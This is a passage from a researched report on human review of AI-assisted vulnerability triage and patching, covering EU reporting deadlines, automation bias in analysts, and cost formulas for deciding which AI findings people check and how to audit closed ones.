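EU law explicitly assigns one of these responsibilities. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital elements to report any actively exploited vulnerability in them. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the vulnerability and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

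The duty to report depends on evidence of attacks rather than on severity, so a manufacturer has to report an exploited Medium flaw but not an unexploited Critical one. The duty also covers flaws in components. If a company sells a document system built on Folio and learns that attackers are using the "../" flaw against its customers, it must report the flaw even though volunteers wrote the faulty code. Volunteers who offer Folio for free, outside any commercial activity, don't have a manufacturer's duties.

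An AI system could watch for signs of attack and draft the early warning. But the Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one for which there is reliable evidence that someone has used it without the system owner's permission. The manufacturer has to decide whether its evidence is reliable, and it remains responsible for that decision even if it uses an AI system to make it. A company that lets a model close customer complaints automatically could miss the start of the 24 hours it has to send the warning.

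### When the lookup finds nothing

Automated prioritisation depends on public records that people have to complete. The NVD used to add a severity score and a list of affected products to nearly every CVE record. NIST (2026) reports that submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NVD staff fell behind even though they completed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year.

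Security Magazine reports that since April 2026 NIST has prioritised flaws in the KEV catalogue and in federal or critical software. NIST labels the others "Lowest Priority" and may never complete their records. It also moved unfinished records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. It no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the CVE has already given one.

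The missing product lists may matter more than the missing scores. A program can't warn the museum about a flaw in Folio unless it can match the record to the software on the museum's server. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat told the CVE Program's forum that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers already make this matching difficult and force people to do it by hand. If a record has no product list, the museum could get no warning, just as it would if Folio had no flaw.

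The new system also helps late with the flaws for which early help would be most useful. NIST aims to complete records for KEV entries within one business day, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), but a flaw enters that catalogue only after attackers have used it. Before then, a flaw in a program like Folio may have only a rating from the program's maintainers or the finder. Users can email NIST to ask for a particular record, but this helps only if they already suspect that the flaw matters.

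Other databases are under similar pressure. According to Pixee, GitHub published 1,560 reviewed advisories in May 2026, five times its usual monthly number, yet its review times grew from days to weeks. A team's program should therefore report "no data" as a separate result and send those cases to a person, instead of treating an empty record as low priority.

### More reports than repairs

Prioritising flaws helps little if hardly anyone can fix them. Tuskira counted 1,596 flaws that Anthropic's programme reported to maintainers over about nine weeks in spring 2026. That is about 25 reports a day, compared with about one and a half credited repairs a day, a ratio Tuskira puts at 16.5 to 1.

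There are several reasons to doubt that number. Some maintainers ship fixes without mentioning the report, so Tuskira treats the 6% of flaws with a known patch as a minimum. Help Net Security calls the 1,596 flaws verified, but Anthropic had by then sent more than a thousand reports without outside review. Some of the reported bugs may not be worth fixing. Tuskira also sells a product for deciding which flaws to fix.

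The ratio also doesn't distinguish slow repairs from repairs that never happen. Suppose reports arrive evenly for 63 days and maintainers fix every flaw 59 days after receiving the report. By day 63, they will have fixed only the flaws reported in the first four days, about 6% of the total, even though they will eventually fix them all. A better measure would take all the reports from one week and count how many have a fix after 30, 90 and 180 days.

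Even so, the backlog is real. By November the same programme had one known patch for every eight reports. In Tuskira's data, maintainers took a median of about five hours to acknowledge a report, so they aren't ignoring the reports, but they don't have time to do the repairs.

A maintainer's fix also has to reach everyone else who uses the software. A single flaw in the image-processing program ImageMagick can affect 18 or more packages that other groups build from it, and each group has to produce an update. Organisations then commonly spend two to six weeks testing the update. Tuskira estimates that it takes three to five months to get from the first private report of a flaw to a fix on an organisation's own servers.

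Organisations fall behind on fixing even the flaws that matter most. According to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, cited by Tenable, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalogue in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix was 43 days. Better prioritisation alone can't solve this, because these flaws were already top priorities.

### Sending fixes instead of findings

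One response is to give maintainers a repair along with the report. OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits launched a programme, Patch the Planet, on 22 June 2026. According to Tech Trenches, they used AI models to search 19 open-source projects in the first week and filed 64 pull requests, which are proposed code changes. Trail of Bits' engineers triaged every finding before it reached a maintainer and reproduced the evidence against the project's real code.

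The programme moves work from volunteers to paid engineers, as GitHub and Microsoft's MDASH pilot did. This is sensible because an engineer who checks findings all week gets faster at it, while a volunteer may see only a few a year. It also means the number of available engineers limits how far the programme can grow. The first week's figures don't show how many of the 64 changes the maintainers accepted, or how many hours the engineers spent on each.

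Maintainers who receive a proposed fix still have to understand it, decide whether it fits the project and look after it for years. They can assess the fix faster when someone they trust has already confirmed that the flaw is real.

### Reviewing a patch that an AI wrote

AI systems can write many of these fixes. About 80% of the AI-written fixes that Capital One's Chris Nims discussed needed no changes, but a reviewer can't tell in advance which ones. Tests can catch some of the faulty fixes. If 20 out of 100 fixes are faulty and tests catch 15, then 5 of the 85 that pass are still faulty, or about 6%. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what the software does.

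Rerunning the original proof of concept is only the first test. The reviewer also has to look for problems that it can't reveal:

| What may be wrong | Example in Folio | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The patch blocks only one form of the attack | It removes "../" once but not from a nested string | Try variants and find the underlying cause |
| The same mistake remains elsewhere | The preview page builds file names in the same way | Search the code for the same pattern |
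| The patch breaks something people need | Documents on a linked disk no longer open | Test ordinary tasks on realistic installations |
| The patch adds a new flaw | An error message now shows clients the server's folder names | Review the patch as new code |

A model, preferably one that didn't write the patch, can help with all four checks. It can generate variants of an attack or search for similar code much faster than a person. The third check is the hardest to automate because there may be no written record of what users need. Help Net Security gives two further examples. Repairing a memory error can change a program's timing, and stricter input validation can reject data that worked before.

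Tests before release miss some of these problems. Tech Trenches cites a Lightrun survey of 200 engineering leaders, in which 43% of AI-generated code changes needed manual debugging after passing tests and going into use. Lightrun sells debugging tools, and the survey covers all kinds of code, so the figure for security patches could be quite different. But security patches pose an added difficulty because teams often install them in a hurry.

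Some attendees at the CVE Program's forum said they receive so many reports that they have to fix first and evaluate later. That is riskier for the clinic than for a company that can withdraw a bad patch within minutes, because a faulty update could stop patients from getting their results until someone notices. The clinic should first install the patch on a copy of its server, open a few real documents as a patient would, and check that it can restore the old version.

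## How AI advice changes the reviewer's judgement

Security teams often have a person check an AI system's output. This improves the result only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than they add. Suppose an AI rates the severity of 100 findings and gets 80 right. If a reviewer checks all 100, corrects 8 of the wrong ratings, and makes 8 of the right ones wrong, the team still has 80 right ratings.

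In general, if *a* is the share of ratings the AI gets right, *c* the share of its wrong ratings that the reviewer corrects and *d* the share of its right ratings that the reviewer spoils, the reviewer helps only if

*c*(1 − *a*) > *da*.

This gets harder as the AI improves. If the same reviewer checked 100 ratings from an AI that got 95 right, they would fix two of its five mistakes and wrongly change nine or ten of its correct ratings.

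Experiments in other fields fit this arithmetic. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses came in decision-making tasks. Adding the AI improved results when people alone were better than the AI, but adding people made results worse when the AI alone was better.

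### Three ways a severity rating goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or to miss what the machine did not flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, describes both errors. Anchoring is a separate problem in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have already seen.

Each of them can make the rating of Folio's "../" flaw wrong. The flaw scores 6.5 because a client with an account can read files. The middle row is for a hypothetical version of Folio in which the same flaw also lets clients overwrite files.

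| Mistake | AI's score | What the analyst does | Correct score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a wrong rating | 7.5, assuming that no login is needed | Approves it without trying to open the page | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Missing what the AI didn't flag | 6.5, for reading files | Confirms that clients can read files and never asks about overwriting | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| Anchoring | 10.0 | Rejects it as far too high, but gives the AI the benefit of the doubt about the stolen database password | 6.5 | 8.8 |

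Anchoring is the hardest effect of AI advice to notice afterwards. Suppose an analyst would have chosen a score of 6.5 on her own, but settles on a higher one after seeing the AI's 10.0. Her judgement looks independent in the records because she disagreed with the AI, even though its score influenced hers.

### The closest experiment

Few controlled experiments compare security staff working with and without AI advice, and none of those below tests severity ratings. The closest in method is *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Bono works for Microsoft and tested a Microsoft product, an AI agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious.

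Bono had 167 professional security analysts sort 25 emails each into malicious and harmless. One group of 52 worked without AI. Another group of 56 saw the AI agent's verdict on each email with a short reason, and the emails it flagged as malicious came first. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so he planted two in each analyst's queue by labeling one malicious email "harmless" and one harmless email "malicious".

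| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts' error rate without AI | Analysts' error rate with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 18% | 12% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted) | 48% | 54% |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted) | 17% | 46% |

The advice helped when it was right, especially on harmless emails. But when the agent wrongly labeled an attack harmless, analysts who saw that verdict missed the attack almost three times as often as those who didn't see it.

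Bono concludes that analysts don't accept "malicious" verdicts without question, since the 48% and 54% are close. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because each analyst saw only one such email. With so little data, the true difference could be anywhere from 13 points in one direction to 25 in the other.

He also concludes that the agent should keep closing the emails it considers harmless without showing them to anyone, because analysts mostly agree with it anyway. This follows if the only alternative is a reviewer who has seen the agent's verdict. However, analysts without AI caught 83% of the same planted attacks, so a reviewer who checks closed emails without seeing the verdict could be useful. Reviewers would probably catch fewer of the agent's real mistakes, because the agent had caught the planted attacks, and an email that fools it may be harder for people too.

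Some of the 29-point difference may come from the order of the emails rather than the AI's verdict. In the AI group, the planted attack was among 19 harmless emails at the end of the queue, while the other group saw its emails in random order. After a dozen harmless emails in a row, an analyst may stop checking carefully, whether or not an AI has commented on them.

Agreeing with the agent was also a sensible strategy. Bono told the analysts, correctly, that 95% of its "harmless" verdicts were right, and he gave four points for identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless one. On the 20 emails marked "harmless", an analyst who always agreed would have earned 19 points. The published rates imply an average of about 18.5 points for analysts who saw the verdicts and about 15.7 for those without AI. Telling people how accurate a tool is, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*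 lists among the possible remedies, doesn't make them an independent check on a tool that is usually right.

On those 20 emails, analysts in the AI group raised about four fewer false alarms each, on average, but missed 0.29 more attacks. The advice therefore does more good than harm unless a missed attack is at least 14 times as harmful as a false alarm. For a company that receives thousands of suspicious emails, a missed attack could fall on either side of that threshold. Missing a flaw that exposes patients' test results seems more than 14 times as harmful as a false alarm.

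### Code reviewers and reverse engineers

Code review is closer to judging vulnerabilities. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues gave 29 developers small programs with planted faults, such as a conversion to base 16 that used base 8. Most reviewed one program from scratch and another starting from a review written by GPT-4.

The developers found a median of 50% of the planted faults, with or without GPT-4's review. That is disappointing for the reviews done with help, because GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the faults on average, so the developers added very little. If they had searched first and read GPT-4's review afterwards, and if the developers and GPT-4 had missed faults independently, the combined result would have been about 71%. People and models tend to miss the same difficult faults, so the real figure would be lower, but it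 could still have been well above 50%.

Recordings of developers at work showed that when they had an AI review, they stayed near the lines it mentioned. Across all their reviews, they commented on 371 different lines with the AI review, compared with 484 when they worked alone. They kept most of the AI's comments (7.1 of 8.8 on average) and submitted longer reviews, but the extra comments were mostly about minor matters. The AI review saved them no time because they had to check each comment against the code.

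These were general faults in programs of at most 528 lines, and GPT-4 is an old model. A current scanner would find far more than 42%, but reviewers would still tend to look at the code it flags, and any faults it missed would be elsewhere.

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied 48 people looking for flaws in compiled programs, each of whom analysed one program with a language model and another without. With the model, novices roughly doubled the rate at which they understood the program and reached the experts' level, while the experts gained little. Three participants reported a memory flaw that the model had invented, even though they had spent more than three times the usual time on the functions concerned.

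Overall, though, the model didn't make people worse. Ten solutions written with its help contained a misunderstanding, the same number as without it. Participants who made more use of the model's "find vulnerability" function understood the program less well, but this may be because people who were stuck were more likely to try it.

Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes a broader experiment with similar results. People using a language model did better at routine tasks such as spotting phishing, but sometimes followed wrong suggestions when matching defences to complex threats.

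Two proposed experiments may provide more direct evidence. Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, plan to compare people who repair vulnerabilities with and without a language model, using hidden tests to catch patches that keep the code working but don't fix the flaw. They have run only a small pilot. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), which surveys staff who watch for attacks in security operations centres, proposes a similar experiment for alerts. Earlier studies of such teams reported concern about false alarms, but the survey's participants worry more about the model missing a real attack.

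### Does it affect experts at their own work?

Many of the studies that show automation bias tested people with little reason to care about the task. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that didn't. Much of the evidence for the bias came from paid online workers doing unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that didn't detect it tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies that did detect it in such experts found a much weaker effect.

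Security analysts might therefore do better than these experiments suggest. Bono's result is some evidence against that, since his participants were professionals doing a familiar task. But they weren't protecting their own employer, and they were trying to score points and work quickly.

Experience seems to help reviewers resist an AI's mistakes, but it can also lead them to ignore good advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists assessed samples with and without an AI's estimate and showed both automation bias and anchoring. Those with more experience relied on the AI less. Reliance rose under time pressure, and most triage teams are short of time.

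### Queues built never to miss anything

Casey Ellis helped build the triage queues at Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounty programmes. In *Needle problem?* (2026), he explains that the queues followed one principle, never to dismiss a real vulnerability as false. A false report wastes an hour, but dismissing a real one convinces the researcher that the programme isn't worth the effort and leaves the flaw for somebody who may not report it.

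Ellis still thinks the principle is right, but it requires a skilled person to spend an hour checking every plausible report. That works while plausible false reports are rare. He cites a conference talk by Joe Miller about Microsoft's queue, where submissions have grown tenfold to about 10,000 a month. The share with nothing to fix peaked at 42% and has since fallen to 24%. An engineer needs at least an hour to confirm that a reported problem doesn't exist, so these reports now take at least 2,400 hours a month, the full working time of about 15 engineers. At the earlier volume of about 1,000 submissions a month, even a 42% share would have taken only about 420 hours.

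A team that doesn't have those hours has to skip some checks or shorten them. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports that two-thirds of security operations teams can't keep up with their alerts, and that in many organisations nearly half of alerts go uninvestigated. A vulnerability team that promises to read everything may instead shorten each check without saying so.

Long runs of false reports also change what a reviewer expects. If 98 of the last 100 denial-of-service reports were false, a reviewer can reasonably expect the next one to be false. This is dangerous because a reviewer who closes such reports after two minutes will nearly always be right, and so will see no sign in their daily work that they have stopped checking.

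Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) describes alert fatigue as well known, but also cites a 2019 study which argued that false alarms had no significant effect on the operations it examined. Neither claim is based on measurements of people who review vulnerability reports.

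Many programmes have responded by limiting who may submit and how often. Ellis accepts this as a stopgap but not as a permanent solution, because a person who has found a real flaw still knows about it after the programme turns them away.

### Rating before seeing the AI's rating

The most direct remedy for anchoring is to hide the AI's rating until the reviewer has recorded their own. Liu and Gao experimented on language models rather than people, but they cite research in which asking people to decide first reduced over-reliance on AI. For code review, Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers submit their own comments before seeing the AI's. Elastic's second AI reviewer also works in this order.

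If reviewers rate findings without seeing the AI's ratings, those ratings save them no time. At five minutes per rating, the median among the raters in Wunder and colleagues' survey, 1,000 findings take 83 hours. The lost savings may be smaller than this suggests, though. In Bono's experiment, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. He attributes 83% of that gain to the emails they no longer had to read and 17% to seeing the agent's verdicts and reasons. A team could let the AI choose what people look at, hide its verdicts and keep most of the gain in speed, but it would then need to check separately for attacks the AI wrongly dismissed.

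People who have committed to an answer may also defend it too stubbornly. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, people typically adopt advice at a rate of only about 30%. If the AI is the better rater, a reviewer who rates first and then won't change the rating loses the benefit of the AI's better judgement.

Having analysts rate each case before they see the AI's advice does produce useful records. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) describes two measures that compare a person's answers before and after the advice: how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who were right resist wrong advice. Suppose an analyst's first rating was wrong and the AI's was right in 50 cases, and she switched to the AI's rating in 35 of them. In another 20 cases she was right and the AI was wrong, and she switched in 5. The advice corrected 35 of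 her ratings and made 5 wrong, so she uses it well. A team that stores only the final rating can't calculate either measure.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

An AI system can report what it observed and leave the rating to the analyst. For Folio, it could show the request it sent and the file it got back, and state that it was logged in as an ordinary client. The analyst can repeat the request in a minute. An argument for a "High" rating takes longer to check and is easier to accept.

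Explanations don't reliably reduce over-reliance on AI advice. The research Liu and Gao cited found that they can increase it, and that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than working it out alone. A reproducible test makes the answer that easy to check, but a long argument about what an attacker might do next usually doesn't.

Asking reviewers to name the fact behind their decision would show whether they had used the evidence. Moosmann and colleagues showed real alarms, without AI advice, to 12 analysts at one security operations centre. The analysts' decisions were right 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted which analysts could explain their decisions. An analyst can therefore agree with a correct AI rating for a bad reason, and the same reason will lead to a wrong rating for another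 alarm.

Some tools show a probability instead of a verdict, which helps only if the analyst knows what to do with it. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, give the rule for the lowest probability that justifies an investigation:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the team should investigate every finding with more than a 9% chance of being exploitable. But an analyst who sees "20% likely to be exploitable" could easily read it as a reason to close the finding. Chowdhury and Tanvir tested their rule on simulated analysts, so their results don't show how real ones would respond.

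The AI's evidence can also mislead by omission. If the AI shows only requests that read files, the reviewer is no more likely to think of requests that overwrite them. Before opening the AI's evidence, a reviewer should therefore write down what they expect to check.

### Rotating reviewers

Moving people between tasks is a common response to fatigue, but it doesn't appear to have been tested on vulnerability review. It seems reasonable that a reviewer who spends the morning on patches will read reports more carefully in the afternoon.

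Rotation has a drawback specific to this work, which is that reviewers lose the use of what they know about a product. Someone who knows that Folio's download page needs a login, and that two of its client accounts belong to one company, can settle some findings at a glance. A newcomer lacks that knowledge and may lean on the AI more. A team could limit this by rotating people between kinds of task within one product rather than between products. Rotation also doesn't reduce anchoring, since a fresh reviewer who sees a severity score of 10.0 is as exposed to it as a tired one.

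### Reading an overturn rate

Many teams track how often reviewers change the AI's rating. A low rate is usually presented as a sign that the AI is good. It is equally what one would see if nobody were checking. Suppose two teams each review 1,000 AI ratings, and their reviewers change only wrong ratings:

| | Team with a good AI and attentive reviewers | Team with a poor AI and inattentive reviewers |
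|---|---|---|
| Wrong ratings from the AI | 25 | 200 |
| Share of them that reviewers catch | 80% | 10% |
| Ratings overturned | 20 (2%) | 20 (2%) |
| Wrong ratings left after review | 5 | 180 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 50 | 40 | 5 |

The two teams have the same overturn rate and differ only in the last row, the catch rate, which is measured on known test cases. Each team can also use its catch rate to estimate how many ratings its AI got wrong. Dividing the 20 overturned ratings by the catch rate gives 25 wrong ratings for one team and 200 for the other.

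A high overturn rate isn't reassuring either. The analysts in Bono's experiment rejected about 16% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts, though only 5% of those verdicts were wrong. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists signs of excessive reliance, such as accepting advice more often than it is right, or accepting wrong advice more often than right advice. Bono's analysts showed neither sign, yet five out of six of their rejections were mistakes, and they missed 46% of the planted attacks. Only the comparison with people who hadn't seen the verdicts revealed how the verdicts had affected the analysts' judgement.

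The same problem affects any accuracy figure taken from normal use. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a working security operations centre and warns that the centre's analysts can't independently judge the assistant's accuracy, because its reasoning influenced them. Elastic's 85% agreement figure avoids this problem because engineers decided those reports before the system existed. The figures Elastic has promised from live use will have the problem unless engineers decide each report before they see the system's recommendation.

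A team can make test cases by copying Bono's method. The team takes a finding whose rating everyone agrees on, replaces the AI's rating with a wrong one and attaches a plausible reason. For the "../" flaw, the wrong rating could be 4.9, with a note that only administrators can reach the page. Some of the planted ratings should be too high and some too low, because reviewers may be much better at catching one kind than the other. The team also needs to check a sample of the ratings that reviewers overturned, since reviewers sometimes change correct ones.

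In these tests, fifty severity ratings at five minutes each take about four hours, but fifty plausible false reports at an hour each take more than a week of one person's work. Smaller sets take less time but give less precise results. A reviewer who catches 8 of 10 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. It is therefore better to pool results across a team, which also makes the tests feel less like a trap for individuals.

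Test cases measure reviewers' attention only to the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. They must also look like the rest of the queue, and experienced reviewers may recognise a test case that reuses an old finding. Somebody has to remove the test cases before they reach a maintainer or a deadline report. If one escaped into a public tracker, it would add another false report to a maintainer's queue.

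## A rule for deciding what people review

A team that knows its reviewers' catch rate can also work out which findings to send them. It can close a finding without looking at it, have a person review it, or fix the code without first checking the finding. The best choice depends on how likely the finding is to need action and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

### The cost of each choice

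| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Close unseen | *pM* |
| Review, then fix or close | *R* + (1 − *s*)*pM* |
| Fix unseen | (1 − *p*)*F* |

Here *p* is the probability that the finding needs action, *M* is the cost of wrongly closing a flaw, *R* is the cost of a review and *F* is the cost of a needless fix. The reviewer recognises a share *s* of real flaws and, for simplicity, is assumed to reject every false finding. The table leaves out the cost of necessary repairs, which the team has to pay for eventually.

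Closing unseen is cheaper than a review when *spM* < *R*, because a review saves *M* only if the flaw is real and the reviewer recognises it. Fixing unseen is cheaper than a review when (1 − *p*)*F* < *R* + (1 − *s*)*pM*. People should therefore see only the findings for which

*R* / (*sM*) < *p* < (*F* − *R*) / (*F* + (1 − *s*)*M*).

Suppose a review costs $100, a wrongly closed flaw $20,000 and a needless fix $500:

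| Reviewer | Close unseen below | Fix unseen above |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises every real flaw | 0.5% | 80% |
| Misses 10% of them | 0.6% | 16% |
| Misses 30% of them | 0.7% | 6% |

The drop from 80% to 16% is so large because dismissing a real flaw costs far more than making a needless fix. Suppose there are 100 findings, each with an even chance of being real. If the team fixes all of them without review, about 50 fixes are needless and cost $25,000. A perfect reviewer could prevent those needless fixes for $10,000. A reviewer who misses 10% of real flaws would cost the same $10,000 but would dismiss about five real flaws, which adds $100,000.

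Fixing a finding unseen means that no one checks whether it is right before it is fixed. Someone can still review the patch, and *F* should include the cost of that review when the finding is false.

When a review takes as much effort as a needless fix, reviewing first never saves effort. This may be the case at curl, where assessing a report is slow but, according to Stenberg, fixing a confirmed problem is usually quick. However, the fix may be quick only because the assessment has already explained the bug. *F* should also include the work that a needless CVE record creates for other people's security teams.

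*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) found a similar effect in a simulation of network alerts. The simulated analyst recognised 90% of real attacks. When the analyst reviewed 12% of the alerts, the system responded to 97.1% of attacks, but when the analyst reviewed every alert, it responded to only 88.5%. However, full review reduced the share of harmless events that triggered a response, from 12.6% to 0.7%.

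Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that an intermediate amount of review is best. Their equations don't support this, because the simulated analyst picks alerts at random. If misses, false alarms and reviews each have a fixed weight, every extra random review adds the same value, so the team should review either nothing or as much as it can. Partial review is best only if the team chooses which alerts to review.

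### Estimating the probability

The rule requires *p* to be calibrated, so that about 5% of the findings a tool rates at 5% need action. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) measures calibration by the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A model that always reports 100% confidence but is right 20% of the time has an error of 0.8. The standard calculation sorts confidence into ten equal bands, which is too coarse for this rule. Findings rated at 0.3% and 9% would share a band, though the team should close the first and review the second.

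The team must also use the probability that matches the action it is considering. Curl's maintainers judged 11% of the 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner to be vulnerabilities, while about 91% were real bugs. At the prices above, a team should fix these bugs without human review but have a person review each one before publishing a CVE record.

A good estimate also goes out of date. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) classified 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. Among reports that involved AI and had received a verdict, the share that maintainers confirmed rose by 4.89 percentage points per quarter. At that rate, a year-old estimate could be about 20 points too low.

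Very low probabilities are the hardest to justify. A tool can show that a finding is right with one input that triggers the flaw, but it has to rule out every possible input to show that the finding is wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) gives an example from an Android audio driver. The driver checks that a number is no higher than 16, then uses it to limit how much it writes to a list with 16 places. A very large negative number passes the check and turns into 17 when the program shortens it from 64 to 32 bits, so the driver writes past the end of the list. An AI filter and a manual review had both missed this bug.

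Li and colleagues built EVIDENT, a tool in which a language model helps check a warning but doesn't decide whether to close it. The model writes a small program around the suspicious code, and a static analyser works out every value the code could receive. EVIDENT closes the warning only if the analyser rules out the error and further checks find no sign that the model excluded dangerous inputs.

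They tested it on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of which were real bugs. With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT closed 102 of the 160 false alarms and none of the real bugs. Methods that let GPT-5.5 decide were 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate, but they closed 11 to 18 of the real bugs. At the prices above, their extra closures would save less than $5,000 in reviews but lose at least $198,000 through flaws that a reviewer with a 90% catch rate would have recognised. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it counts both kinds of mistake equally.

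EVIDENT missed none of the 40 bugs, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 7%. The analyser's proof is better evidence than this count. However, the proof covers only the small program the model wrote, and the checks can't guarantee that this program behaves like the driver.

### Estimating the costs

The cost of a missed flaw is hard to estimate because it depends on where the software runs. With a reviewer who misses 10% of real flaws, the limits move like this:

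| Cost of a wrongly closed flaw | Close unseen below | Fix unseen above |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 5.6% | 57% |
| $20,000 | 0.6% | 16% |
| $200,000 | 0.06% | 2% |

The top row might suit the museum that shares press photographs through Folio, and the bottom row might suit the clinic that sends out test results. If a finding has a 4% chance of being real, the museum should close it and the clinic should fix it, both without a reviewer.

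A team that can't put a price on a missed flaw can work out the price its current decisions imply. If it closes findings that have a 2% chance of being real, it is acting as if a missed flaw costs less than about $5,600. The person responsible for the risk can then judge whether that figure seems right.

A needless fix can also cost more than the programmer's time. If one fix in 50 causes an outage that costs $50,000, the average cost of a needless fix rises from $500 to $1,500. The limit for fixing without review then rises from 16% to 40%.

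Real reviewers also accept some false findings. If the reviewer who misses 10% of real flaws also accepts 20% of false findings, the range worth reviewing shrinks from 0.6–16% to 1.1–12.5%. AI advice can change both error rates, so the team should measure them under its reviewers' normal working conditions.

### When reviewers run out of time

OpenSSL, which provides encryption for much of the internet, used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now receives roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If each took four hours to review, the work would have grown from 36 hours a month to 280.

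Limited capacity raises the effective price of a review, because a reviewer who spends an hour on one finding can't spend it on another. The team can raise *R* in the formula until the remaining findings fit the hours it has:

| Effective price of a review | Findings people should see |
|---|---|
| $100 | 0.6% to 16% |
| $200 | 1.1% to 12% |
| $300 | 1.7% to 8% |
| $400 | 2.2% to 4% |

The range narrows towards 2.4%, the point at which closing a finding without review costs the same as fixing it without review. Chowdhury and Tanvir's alert threshold gives the same figure, 500 / (500 + 20,000). An overloaded team should therefore fix the findings most likely to be real without review, and have people review the ones where the choice between closing and fixing is closest.

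Overload can also make reviewers worse, as *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) assumes in its model of a company with limited repair capacity. If tired reviewers miss 30% of real flaws instead of 10%, the team should lower its threshold for fixing things without review from 16% to 6%, which leaves reviewers less to check.

Fixing more findings without reviewing them first helps only if somebody has time to make the fixes. Some of the evidence on this is encouraging. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examined how quickly Linux distributions such as Debian and Red Hat shipped fixes for vulnerabilities found through Anthropic's Glasswing programme. The median time to ship a fix stayed at one day, and the data rule out a fall of more than about 11 percentage points in the share fixed within 90 days. But distributions mostly package fixes written by other projects, so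 this result doesn't cover the volunteers who have to judge the findings and write the fixes.

### Auditing the closed findings

When a team closes findings without anyone reviewing them, nobody notices its mistakes, so it should reopen a random sample and review those findings carefully. Suppose that 1% of a large pile of closed findings need action. A random sample of *n* findings contains none of these with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 299. An audit of 299 findings therefore has a 95% chance of including at least one wrongly closed flaw, and costs about $30,000 at $100 per review. If the auditors miss 10% of real flaws, they need to review 332 findings for the same chance of recognising one.

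A clean audit of 299 findings shows only that the rate is probably below 1%. In the worked example, closing findings without human review makes sense only if the rate is below 0.56%. An audit large enough to detect that rate needs 538 findings, or 598 with the weaker auditors.

If an audit finds one flaw, the team should find out why the tool closed that finding and look for others like it. One flaw doesn't prove that the team should stop closing findings unseen. Even if only 0.2% of the closed findings need action, which is acceptable at these prices, an audit of 299 has a 45% chance of including at least one.

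"Miss rate" can also mean the share of real flaws that the tool closes, which takes a much bigger audit to check. Suppose a tool sorts 10,000 findings, of which 1,000 are real, and closes ten real ones along with the 9,000 false ones. It has missed 1% of the real flaws, but only about one in 900 closed findings is real. The team would have to reopen about 2,300 closed findings to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten.

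An audit that samples all closed findings together can miss a problem with one kind of flaw. If a tenth of the closed findings concern permissions, a sample of 299 includes about 30 of them. Even if the tool were wrong about 5% of permission findings, there would be about a one in five chance that those 30 included no mistakes. The team should therefore draw a separate sample for each important kind of flaw. It should also mix the audited findings into the normal queue, because reviewers who know that a tool closed a finding may expect it to be false.

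Random audits also help against people who adapt to the rule. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) models choosing which alerts to investigate as a game against an attacker who responds to the defender's choices. In code review, a malicious contributor who knows that nobody reads findings rated below 0.5% could rewrite a deliberate flaw until the scanner rates it at 0.4%. If reviewers also read a random sample of those findings, the contributor can't be sure that the flaw will go unread.

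### Research on learning to defer

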